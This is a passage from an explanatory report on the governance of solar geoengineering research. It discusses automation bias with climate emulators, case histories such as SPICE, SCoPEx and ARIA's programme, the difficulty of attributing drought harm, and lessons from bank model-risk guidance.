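| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The detailed version does worse when the AI is right less than about 47% of the time. Nobody knows how often an emulator's forecasts of regional rainfall under aerosol injection are right.

Some kinds of explanation help people more than others. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no significant improvement. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists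 adopted it 63–80% of the time, far more often than they adopted a wrong diagnosis in the other formats. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 giving better answers in that format, and the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

The result for lists suggests that showing ministers a handful of emulator maps may be a poor way to convey uncertainty, especially if every map comes from the same climate model.

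### People also reject good models

Automation bias leads people to trust models too much, but people can also trust them too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who saw an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had watched it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

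In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. On easier tasks in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a computer system that had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

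In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Reflective's Simulator lets users adjust the plan rather than the forecast, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, users could trust a map more because they had moved the sliders themselves, even though moving them is no evidence that the map is right.

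Climate scientists may be underusing emulators. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* found only two practical applications among the 60 papers that cited the emulator ACE2. It suggests this is because climate researchers often lack the specialised knowledge or access to use emulators, and because they prefer familiar models whose faults they understand. The paper links this preference to a well-known finding that people prefer a known risk to an unknown one.

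The count is weak evidence that researchers rejected the emulator irrationally. The original ACE2 paper dates from 2025, so they had had little time to use it. Some reluctance was also justified, because Baxter and colleagues later found flaws in ACE2-ERA5. Distrust is a mistake only if the model is more reliable than users think, which they can learn only by comparing its answers with what happens.

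### How hurricane forecasters learn whom to trust

While a storm is active, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue a new official forecast every six hours, using physics-based models, AI models and averages of several models. Some of these averages give more weight to models with better records. After each season, the centre compares the forecasts with each storm's actual track and strength, as reconstructed from satellite, aircraft and surface measurements, and publishes the average errors of the models and of its own forecasters.

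The centre has used AI models since June 2025. It ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), which reports that the model can forecast three days ahead about as well as earlier models could forecast two. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, compares the model with the centre's official forecasts in the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm tracks better, by up to 30% at five days, but predicted strength only about as well.

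By this measure, the forecasters would have predicted tracks better by relying more on the model. They can see this in their published errors and adjust before the next season. They can also learn to trust the model more for tracks than for strength, which is more useful than a general opinion about AI.

Even so, a good record takes time to build. Suppose a tool has passed every one of *n* independent checks. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

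1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Forecasts for the same storm depend on each other, so each storm counts as roughly one check of the tool. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms. The tool's true failure rate could still be as high as 95% after a single success, 19% after one perfect season, and 4% after five perfect seasons.

### What geoengineering lacks

Hurricane forecasters can correct their trust in a model because they get quick feedback, repeated trials and an independent record of what happened. Solar geoengineering would provide very little of any of these.

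| Condition | Hurricane forecasting | Aerosol injection |
|---|---|---|
| Time before users learn the outcome | Five days or less for a track forecast | Months for the haze, years for global temperature, years or decades for regional rainfall |
| Repeated trials | About 14 named Atlantic storms a year | One programme on one planet |
| Independent record | Observations show where the storm went | Observations show the climate with injection, but only a model can estimate the climate without it |

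The last row would remain a problem even after decades of data. If rainfall in the Sahel fell by 10% during a programme, rain gauges could measure the decline. But to decide whether injection had caused it, scientists would need to estimate how much rain there would have been without injection, and they would probably use the same kinds of climate model whose reliability was in question.

Feedback would be better for the aerosol step of an emulator's calculation, because satellites could measure the haze within months. If that step proved right, people might trust the rainfall map too, although the two steps can fail independently. Radiologists in the mammogram study followed wrong suggestions after ten correct ones, which gives some reason for concern, but applying that result to emulators is an extrapolation.

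Experts may overlook the conditions attached to a model's results. In *Escape from model-land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith describe "model-land" as an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect. People enter it when they treat model results as facts about the real world, for example by assuming there is a 90% chance of more rain because 90 of 100 runs were wetter. Thompson and Smith contrast weather-like problems, where modellers can compare many forecasts with outcomes, with climate-like problems, where they must extrapolate to conditions without such a record. They suggest leaving model-land by testing the model repeatedly against new observations or by using expert judgement about how the model and the world might differ. For sustained aerosol injection, only expert judgement is available so far.

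Expert judgement can catch a model's errors, as it did when Farley and colleagues found the cancelling errors in CIDER's British version. But they had built the tool and had a full model to compare it with, advantages that an adviser who downloads a map would not have.

No published study appears to have measured automation bias in decisions about solar geoengineering. The evidence comes from experiments on students, pilots, clinicians, trainee teachers and cadets, who usually had minutes to decide and whose answers the researchers could mark as right or wrong. A government would have months or years, many advisers and probably vocal opponents, which could make it check more carefully. But it would have no instrument that could quickly confirm the model's answer, and its advisers might all rely on results from the same few climate models. The experiments give reason to worry about deference,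 but they do not show how large the effect would be.

Researchers could measure some of this deference now. They could give officials or experts an emulator's results for several injection plans, alter some of the maps so that they contradict a full simulation, and randomly assign some participants to record their own expectations first. They could also leave out an important harm and count how many participants ask about it. Sikorsky and colleagues have already shown Simulator maps to policy experts in a security exercise, so recruiting participants should be feasible. The trial would show how often people catch errors that a full simulation can reveal.

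## How aerosol research has been governed so far

No rule requires a government to run such a trial, or any other check, before relying on an emulator. Academics, funders, universities and legislators have written many rules for solar geoengineering research since 2009. But reviewers have examined particular projects almost always because someone wanted to take equipment outdoors.

Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, trace the field's history from 2006 to 2024 and reject the common description of it as ungoverned. They find that most of the activity took place in a handful of rich countries, although poorer, climate-vulnerable ones have the most at stake. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, compares the main outdoor projects. Jinnah and Talati both sat on the committee that reviewed Harvard's experiment, and Talati now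 sits on a British one, so they know the cases well but also have some stake in the idea that such committees are worthwhile.

### Principles and a United Nations decision

The Royal Society's first report on geoengineering, in 2009, concluded that governance was missing and should come before any deployment. When a House of Commons committee took up the subject, a group of academics gave the committee five recommendations, which became known as the Oxford Principles. Under the principles, governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good, let the public take part in decisions and have governance in place before deployment. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results, and independent experts should assess the impacts. Jinnah and Dove found the principles repeated in nearly all later expert assessments.

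The disclosure principle applies to computer simulations as well as balloon experiments, but nobody enforces it or the principles that followed. Recommendations from a 2010 conference at Asilomar in California included open research and repeated independent assessments of progress. A 2017 code of conduct covered access to information and public participation, and the American Geophysical Union published an ethical framework in 2024. Talati notes that no international body is now able or willing to govern the research.

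In 2010, the parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity also adopted a decision on geoengineering. Jinnah and Dove explain why it is neither a ban nor a moratorium, though people often call it one. The decision "invites" governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until adequate controls exist, where a binding text would have used "shall". It does not cover modelling, or small experiments that would not affect biodiversity. The United States, where much of the research happens, is not a party to the convention.

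### The SPICE balloon

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British project that public research councils funded from 2010. It studied candidate particles, ways to deliver them and their likely effects. It also planned to test a scaled-down delivery system, a tethered balloon with a hose that would have sprayed a small amount of water.

The research councils withheld money for the outdoor test until the team had passed a review called a "stage gate". An independent panel of academics and one NGO representative advised on whether the project met five criteria. One covered safety and risk management, and another covered legal compliance. The other three required the team to explain the project clearly to the public, think through its possible future uses and consult interested groups. In 2011 the panel asked for more work on those three, and the councils postponed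 the test.

The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, for reasons that Jinnah and Dove describe as complex and still disputed. These include a patent involving a team member and wider worries about governance and public engagement. Campaigners opposed to all geoengineering research had also made the balloon famous.

SPICE's outdoor test, which would have sprayed water from a hose, posed almost no physical danger. The review panel was mostly judging what the test might lead to and whether the public had had a say in it. SPICE's research on climate effects could have raised the same questions, but the panel's review controlled funding only for the outdoor test.

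### Harvard's SCoPEx

David Keith and Frank Keutsch of Harvard University proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) in 2014. A balloon would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, less than the mass of particles an ordinary flight emits, and instruments would have measured how the chemistry of the air changed. The results would have improved stratospheric models.

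Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, five years after the experiment was proposed. According to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, the university wanted advice on the experiment's scientific quality and importance, its risks and how the team would manage them, and whether and how to involve the public. The committee could therefore ask whether the experiment would help modellers, but its remit did not cover the models themselves.

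In 2021 the SCoPEx team planned a flight in northern Sweden to test its balloon platform. Indigenous Sami leaders strongly opposed it, the project's advisory committee recommended against going ahead, and the researchers called it off. According to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), they considered moving to the United States, but told the committee in late 2023 that they intended to suspend the project. Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024.

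The committee concluded that inventing governance for a single experiment as it went along was immensely difficult. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, which committee members published later in 2024, argues that setting standardised or centralised rules before anyone proposes an experiment could reduce the tension. Jinnah advises researchers to start by familiarising people with the idea and asking for their first reactions, then to involve them more closely as an outdoor experiment becomes likely (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). In Sweden, the Sami learned of a project after other people had already chosen its aims and equipment.

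### Alameda

In 2024, a team led by the University of Washington, with support from the non-profit SilverLining, sprayed salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study the particles' size and how they spread. The test was for marine cloud brightening, a different kind of solar geoengineering in which ships would spray fine sea salt to make low clouds more reflective.

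The organisers checked that the test was legal but set up no review of their own. They began a public campaign only after the test had started and the media had reported it. Local officials realised they had not known the test's full scope. The city council paused the test and then stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

Harvard's SCoPEx project ended despite its openness and formal committee. The Alameda test, which had neither, ended in the same year. In both cases, the people living nearby entered the process late, when their main choice was to accept or refuse.

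### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder that the UK government launched in 2023, has tried to apply these lessons. In spring 2025 it announced 22 projects under a £56.8 million programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. They include modelling, ethics research, studies of volcanoes and five sets of outdoor experiments.

ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets rules for outdoor experiments. An experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the team may not release toxic materials. Before a site is fixed, the team must identify and contact the people the experiment might affect. ARIA then pays for public engagement, in which residents can help design the experiment, and puts the experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. An independent environmental and legal assessment follows.

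An oversight committee of outside experts then reviews the plan and makes a recommendation. ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the final decision. ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply before an experiment begins, and promises to explain any disagreement. Committee members may criticise the decision in public.

The committee's formal power may have shrunk. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (August 2025) stated that the committee could refuse approval on its own initiative the first time a team applied, which would require the team to revise its plan. The current page says the committee recommends revisions and ARIA's programme team "can" direct the researchers to make them. Both versions leave the final decision to ARIA. The 2025 document also lists the members' pay, £575 a day for about a day a month, and their conflicts of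 interest. For example, the chair's university receives money from the programme, although the chair took no part in the proposal or the funding decision.

The one approval on the public record went smoothly. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge wanted to pump seawater onto Arctic sea ice in winter to see whether thicker ice would last longer into the summer. In December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the work on condition that ARIA confirmed compliance with the law and Indigenous rights, and that the team kept talking to local communities. ARIA announced its approval a month later. Symes (2026) reports in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that by April 2026 the Cambridge-led team was working in northern Canada and an Australian team was continuing earlier cloud-brightening research at the Great Barrier Reef. The other three projects were still looking for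 sites.

None of the sponsors in these cases openly overruled its advisers. The British research councils postponed the SPICE test, Harvard's researchers cancelled their Swedish flight, and ARIA funded what its committee recommended. Non-binding advice has therefore been enough so far, but every sponsor was a public body or a university with a reputation to protect. These cases do not show what happens when a sponsor badly wants to go ahead against its advisers' recommendation. An advisory committee also has no say over people its sponsor does not fund, as Talati points out about ARIA.

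### Companies and state bans

Private companies have mostly worked outside these arrangements. Make Sunsets, a Silicon Valley start-up, carried out small releases in Mexico without consulting the government. In January 2023 Mexico responded with a public statement that cited the lack of consultation and prohibited large-scale solar geoengineering. Read literally, the prohibition did not cover the company's releases, which were too small to count as large-scale.

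Stardust, the company whose researchers wrote the safety proposal by Waxman and colleagues, is developing its own reflective particle, which it hopes to patent and sell to governments. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reports that a $60 million round brought its total funding to $75 million. The company planned airborne experiments for April 2026 and aimed to deploy by the end of the decade. In early 2025, it hired a law firm to lobby the US Congress.

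Talati wrote in December 2025 that Stardust had published no peer-reviewed research, accepted no outside oversight and shown no sign of consulting the people its work might affect. Stardust had commissioned a governance report in 2024. Its researchers have published work since Talati wrote, including a safety proposal, but publishing a safety standard for their own product is different from letting someone outside the company apply it.

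Talati reports that some scientists are considering being less open about their work after SCoPEx, and warns that research without public scrutiny could pass to companies or armed forces and increase mistrust between countries. Many Americans already believe, without evidence, that aircraft condensation trails are chemicals sprayed on purpose, and this conspiracy theory has driven much of the legislation in US states.

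In the 2026 legislative session, lawmakers in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict geoengineering or weather modification, and one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The article, which opposes the bans, lists Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida as states that have them. Florida's law prohibits releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. It bars a scientist in Miami from releasing particles from a balloon like Harvard's, but not from simulating a century of injection and sending the maps to any government. In November 2026, the Federation's *Climate Permitting Works* reported that Alaska was turning away from a ban and towards permits with close oversight.

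### Failed resolutions and the African position

Governments have twice failed to agree on modest proposals on geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly, where all member states discuss environmental policy. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries proposed an assessment of geoengineering technologies, their risks and the rules that applied to them, but withdrew the proposal before a vote. Jinnah and Dove attribute the failure to disagreements about precaution and existing governance, and to the delegations' lack of technical understanding.

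Switzerland tried again in February 2024 with a proposal for a scientific expert group. *African Countries Call for the Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering*, published by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, describes how African countries led by Djibouti opposed it. They wanted the UN Environment Programme to run a repository where governments and others could submit information, and they repeated an earlier call for a global agreement not to use the technology. Vanuatu, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Colombia came to support them. The United States and Saudi Arabia formed a separate bloc. The negotiators did not agree, and Switzerland withdrew the text, a result the campaign welcomed.

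African environment ministers have since hardened their position. In July 2025 they declared their "unequivocal rejection" of aerosol injection and other solar geoengineering, and decided to pursue a non-use agreement in international forums, SRM360 reports. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that nobody tabled a resolution on solar geoengineering at the next Environment Assembly, in December 2025. African governments instead began a dialogue with other interested countries alongside the meeting, according to a campaign group's account in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (2025).

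Many African scientists who study solar geoengineering disagree with the campaigners who want research to stop. The Hands Off Mother Earth! Alliance, which also campaigned against SPICE, has urged African governments to ban every geoengineering technology. Others have described research on the continent as neo-colonial experimentation. Klutse and Abiodun, in *SRM Research in Africa Is Not Neo‑Colonial Experimentation*, reply that this description belittles African scientists' work and makes it harder for them to contribute. Degrees' *African scientists call for the continent to lead on SRM research* (2025) summarises a similar argument that Africa should lead both the research and its governance.

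Degrees, a British-based organisation, funds much of this work. By Jinnah and Dove's count, it has supported more than 170 researchers on 37 projects in 22 developing countries, and its first and main fund pays for modelling. The "experiments" in the dispute are therefore largely computer simulations of how injection would affect local rainfall and crops. The ministers' and scientists' positions are partly compatible, because a country can reject deployment and still want its own experts to examine the maps that others produce.

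### Govern the research, stop it or speed it up

Supporters of governed research argue that decisions about solar geoengineering may come whether or not anyone has studied it properly. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, warns that without objective evidence somebody could deploy the technology with little public scrutiny. Talati wants researchers to build engagement and accountability into their plans from the start. This position depends on institutions that mostly do not exist. The programmes closest to this approach cover only their own projects, and a government or company that dislikes the rules can work elsewhere.

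Supporters of a non-use agreement think that better institutions will not solve the problem. The academics who proposed the agreement in 2022 oppose public funding, outdoor experiments, patents and deployment. They also don't want international bodies to endorse solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the UN's climate science panel. More than 500 people have signed their open letter. Frank Biermann of Utrecht University, one of the initiative's leaders, says in IDS's *Scientists call for international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* that deployment cannot be governed fairly, democratically and effectively. If that is right, research mainly helps to normalise a technology that nobody should use. Critics of the proposal reply that keeping the subject out of international assessments would leave governments less able to judge it, including governments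 that wanted to stop someone else from deploying it.

The most concrete disagreement is over small field tests. In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected that ARIA had not shown how its trials could answer the important questions about global deployment, and that the trials might develop equipment that someone reckless could use. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni concede that small experiments cannot settle most large-scale uncertainties. They defend some experiments as a way to improve specific parts of climate models, such as the representation of droplet growth, and would judge each proposal on rigour, safety, usefulness and openness. Visioni helped develop CIDER, so the paper's emphasis on improving models is perhaps unsurprising.

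A third group wants research to go faster. The Federation of American Scientists gives a humanitarian reason, arguing that climate interventions could save countless lives from extreme weather. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a scientist told the panel in September 2026 that solar geoengineering should be treated as a serious option. Others argue on security grounds that a country may need to understand the technology because a rival might use it. Trish Lavery, who leads work on future scenarios for ARIA, makes this case without favouring deployment. Hiar (2026), in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*, reports a former Trump adviser's suggestion that the research might also give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, which is close to what supporters of a non-use agreement fear.

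*Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes the former UN official Cynthia Scharf as saying that the conversation among policymakers is changing mostly in private. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) quotes the organiser, Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy, who believes that existing policy can no longer deliver a safe climate. The organisers had offered travel money to Indigenous, youth and Global South participants, but DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by Talati and a colleague who attended, describes people from the Global South as a small share of those present. DSG, which Talati founded to widen participation in these decisions, also noticed pressure from some participants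 to move faster with fewer constraints. People may speak more frankly in private, but such meetings can shape a field's agenda long before a government has anything to vote on.

### Whether the rules reach computer models

The table shows how far each set of rules extends to somebody who builds or runs a climate model or an emulator.

| Rules | What they cover | What they ask of a modeller |
|---|---|---|
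| Oxford Principles | All geoengineering research | Disclose plans and publish results, voluntarily |
| Biodiversity convention's 2010 decision | Activities that may affect biodiversity | Nothing |
| SPICE stage gate | The outdoor balloon test | Nothing |
| SCoPEx committee | The balloon experiment | Nothing |
| ARIA's principles | All 22 funded projects | Be open about funding, methods and results |
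| ARIA's approval process | The outdoor experiments | Nothing |
| Florida's ban | Releases into the air | Nothing |
| Proposed UN repository | Information that governments and others submit | Possibly submit information on simulations |
| Proposed non-use agreement | Funding, experiments, patents, deployment and official endorsement | Possibly do without public money |

ARIA's requirements come closest to governing models. Its grant holders have signed a binding pledge to publish all experimental data and to let anyone use their patents in research for free. ARIA could interpret "experimental data" to include or exclude simulation output and emulator code, though Symes promises that every result will be public. About half of the oversight committee was in place in time to help ARIA choose its projects, so outside experts had some influence over which modelling work ARIA funded. After selection,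 formal review applies to five of the 22 projects.

The non-use agreement could affect modelling more than any other proposal, but its supporters have not been consistent about whether it covers modelling. Jinnah and Dove point out that the original proposal was for governments to stop funding the development of technologies, which need not include simulations of rainfall. But Biermann argued on a personal blog that all public research money should be reserved for cutting emissions. If the agreement worked that way, a university could not use public funds to check a company's claims about its particles.

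Modellers have set some common standards for themselves. Nearly two dozen groups in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia run the same experiments for GeoMIP, and Jinnah and Dove include the project in their history because it shapes what policymakers learn. But GeoMIP does not try to govern research. Journals use peer reviewers, and expert bodies such as the US National Academies have assessed the published literature. These reviews can catch a bad method, but they are not designed to decide whether a particular emulator is good enough for a particular decision. No rule in the table requires modellers to register a study before running it. Registration would reveal whether someone had simulated a plan and then left it out because the results were unwelcome. CarbonPlan chose to publish its downscaled data, but a company could keep the same kind of data private.

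There are fair reasons to review models more lightly than outdoor experiments. A simulation releases nothing, and a heavy approval process would most burden small teams, such as those that Degrees supports. But reviewers have never considered physical danger alone. SPICE would have released water, and Harvard's Swedish flight was meant to test only the platform. According to ARIA, one of its five outdoor projects exposes milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and brings all of it back to the ground. That project must still pass every stage of the approval process, whereas anyone can use Reflective's Simulator to model a programme of millions of tonnes a year and show a minister the result the same afternoon.

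If people object to small tests because they could make deployment more likely or give a false impression of its effects, the same objection applies to the maps. Talati warns that relying on models without allowing for their uncertainty can lead to false confidence, although every case the article compares involves outdoor equipment or a commercial product.

ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) suggests how this gap could matter in a negotiation. It describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. No group agreed on how to govern aerosol injection. Players used the blurred line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments, and they often ignored the scientists in the room. Countries that could not produce, interpret and verify evidence for themselves did not take part on equal terms. An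 emulator that runs on a laptop would let officials in those countries make their own maps, but they would still need someone to tell them how far to trust the underlying model.

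## Who checks the model and who answers for the decision

An official who receives an injection map usually has to assume that somebody else has checked the model behind it. In a workshop talk transcribed in the National Academies' *Accelerating Climate Progress with AI* (2026), the journalist Kieran White describes how this assumption spreads through a "legitimization pipeline" from scientists to journalists and legislators, and from them to the public. Journalists and legislators rarely have the time or technical knowledge to test the data, so they trust the scientists to have done so, and by passing the result on they make it look more firmly established. White also warns that people are less likely to check a system's output when they trust its source.

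### How responsibility dissolves

Suppose a government starts injecting aerosols after an emulator map shows little change in a neighbouring country's rainfall, and the rains there then fail for several years. The table lists what each group decided and how it could defend itself.

| Group | What it decided | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Climate modellers | Which formulas represent clouds and droplets | They published the model's known rainfall errors and never recommended a plan |
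| Emulator builders | Which simulations to fit and which outputs to offer | They warned users against detailed impact studies |
| Funders | Which models and tools to pay for | They paid for research, not deployment |
| Advisers | Which maps to show the minister | They used a published tool, and no rule required another check |
| Ministers | Whether to inject, where and how much | They followed the scientific advice |
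| The neighbouring government | Whether to object | It had no vote on the plan and no means of testing the map |

These statements could all be true. The builders' defence would be weaker if their warning appeared only in a paper that users of the downloaded maps had never read. The advisers' defence depends on there being no rule, so introducing one would remove it. Ministers would still answer to their own voters, but the farmers who lost their crops would live in another country and could not vote them out.

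### Why harm would be hard to attribute

A government willing to pay for the damage would still need to know which losses its programme had caused. The programme would probably cause some. According to a United Nations brief (2025), models show uneven effects even when the haze is uniform, and in some scenarios certain regions cool sharply while others warm. But Lavery and Scharf point out that injection would give people someone to blame for climate impacts "rightly or not", so governments could also expect claims for droughts that would have happened anyway.

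Whether the programme had done any harm would depend on what it was compared with. In an invented example, a region has a 15% chance of drought each year while the programme is running.

| Compared with | Chance of drought | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The climate before the programme | 10% | A third of the droughts are additional |
| The same years with no injection and more warming | 20% | The programme prevents a quarter of the droughts |
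| Another plan with the same global cooling | 12% | A fifth of the droughts result from the choice of latitudes |

Only the first comparison rests on observations, and it mixes the effects of injection with those of greenhouse gases. The other two need a climate model. If a second model put the chance of drought without injection at 12% instead of 20%, the conclusion would change from injection preventing a quarter of the droughts to injection causing a fifth of them.

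Courts in common-law countries usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. For a single drought, the claimant would have to show that the geoengineering programme had at least doubled the risk. An increase in annual risk from 10% to 15% would not meet that test, even though it would mean 50% more droughts over many years.

Rainfall records would settle the matter very slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when rainfall varies from year to year with a standard deviation σ, scientists need about

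n = (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

years of data. If σ is 20% of average rainfall and the average falls by 10%, *n* is 31 years. Counting droughts is much slower, and it would take about 315 years to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. Both figures assume that scientists know the earlier climate exactly. If every country ran such a test, about ten out of 190 would also find a significant change when nothing had happened.

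Responsibility would be even harder to assign with several injectors. With the illustrative numbers for CIDER's aerosol step, one party injecting a million tonnes a month sustains an aerosol optical depth of 0.141, and two parties each doing so at the same latitude sustain 0.240 together. Either party therefore adds 0.099 if counted second but 0.141 if counted first, and physics does not determine how to divide the difference.

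If operators published simulations with and without injection before the first flight, nobody could choose a convenient comparison after a drought. Governments could also agree to pay whenever measured rainfall fell below a set level, whatever the cause, as some disaster insurance already does. This would avoid disputes about the cause, but somebody would have to fund payments for natural droughts too. DSG's *Key Risks and Governance Challenges* calls for liability structures and monitoring capacity. Monitoring would have to begin years before injection, because a region without a good rainfall record has nothing to compare later rainfall with.

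### What AI could do to democratic control

Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, argue that AI could weaken democratic control of climate policy by narrowing the options and the group of people who can contribute, and by making it harder to hold anyone to account.

Using software to find the best answer to a dispute about values narrows the options. The software's weights determine whose losses count, usually out of public view, and anything that is hard to express as data is left out. Machen and Pearce give the example of farming software that optimises yields and carbon storage and so displaces inherited ways of looking after the land. If ministers used software to search for an injection plan, they might see three plans without knowing that different weights would have produced three others.

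Fewer people contribute because authority moves from those who study the atmosphere or a landscape to those who build models. Machen and Pearce expect AI to concentrate authority further among modellers, who have mostly been white, Western and male, and in private companies in the United States and China. They do not count asking a chatbot about climate science as public participation, because the person asking has no influence on the science or the decision.

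Accountability becomes divided among many people and machines. Machen and Pearce compare this with a declared emergency, in which a government takes extra powers. Citizens may dislike that, but they know who holds the powers, and the emergency is supposed to end. When software becomes part of everyday administration, no one clearly holds the powers and there is no end date. Their example of a successful protest is from 2020, when the British government cancelled exams and used a predictive model to calculate school-leavers' grades. Students protested in the streets and the government reversed the policy. The students could see their own grades and knew which ministry to blame. A farmer under an injection programme would have no individual result to check and would not know whom to blame, and ministers could not reverse a large programme within days.

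The article is a perspective piece that anticipates problems, and its evidence comes mostly from other fields. Many of these problems are older than AI, as Machen and Pearce acknowledge when they criticise the economic models that already shape climate policy. CIDER uses no machine learning, but a search that relied on it would contain the same hidden weights, so avoiding AI would not solve the problem.

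Their four principles apply to simple emulators as well as neural ones. Developers should build AI for a specific field and treat it as one source of knowledge among many. Institutions should put its findings through real debate among experts and the public, including people who reject the goal. Experts and the public should also be able to challenge the values built into the tool. Decision-makers should give weight to knowledge that is hard to quantify. For aerosol injection, the third principle has the most practical consequence. People in affected regions would have to discuss the baseline year and the weights before anyone ran the search, because afterwards they could only argue about the options it selected.

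### Free tools and the countries without supercomputers

Supporters of emulators argue, with good reason, that these tools let more countries take part. An Earth system model needs a supercomputer and specialist staff, which excludes most countries. Reflective presents its Simulator as part of an effort to "democratize access to climate tools". The Degrees Initiative's *GeoMIP-Pattern* describes a dataset, from a project in Mexico, that lets researchers quickly build their own injection scenarios by pattern scaling, such as one country acting alone or injection stopping suddenly. A foreign ministry that can map the effects of such a scenario in an afternoon no longer depends on the injecting country for predictions.

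Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, dispute the general claim that AI tools democratise climate science. They distinguish valuing democracy for its results, such as more data at lower cost, from valuing it because people take part on equal terms. Cheap tools help achieve those results but may do little for equal participation. Poorer countries risk becoming consumers of models they cannot audit, control or adapt. Only 32 countries host the very large data centres that AI companies rely on.

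The tools may also be least accurate where people need them most. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a finding that a seven-day temperature forecast in rich countries is more accurate than a one-day forecast in poor ones. Most AI weather models learn from the ERA5 reanalysis. Its rainfall data come from a model's physics instead of direct measurement, and it agrees less well with observations in parts of the tropics. Training also tends to reduce errors most where data are dense.

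This criticism applies only partly to injection emulators, which learn from climate simulations rather than from ERA5. But downscaling uses records of past local weather, so a detailed map is least reliable where there are few weather stations. CIDER is also easier to audit than a large neural network, because a climate scientist with a laptop can inspect its equations and, if the simulations are public, refit its numbers. Access to the tool doesn't give anyone a say in the decision. Its main benefit is that more people can find mistakes, which helps only if somebody has a duty to respond to them.

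### How banks check their models

Banks have used models for large decisions for decades. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance bases the amount of checking on how a bank uses a model. A sound, accurate model can still be risky if someone misapplies it, and extending a model beyond its original purpose calls for further analysis. Reviewers assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring the model as conditions change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use.

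The supervisors' central principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. Most reviewers of climate models lack that standing. A journal reviewer can delay a paper about an emulator but cannot stop a ministry from using the emulator.

Supervisors also want banks to look at risks across models that share data or assumptions. This applies to injection because nearly all the injection emulators share simulations from one American model. They also expect banks to validate models bought from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. A government buying particles from a company such as Stardust would likewise need to validate the company's climate projections.

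The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, says that the supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. Written advice is also of limited use when a bank does not want to accept its model's results. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had changed the assumptions in an interest-rate model after it showed that the bank was breaching its own limits.

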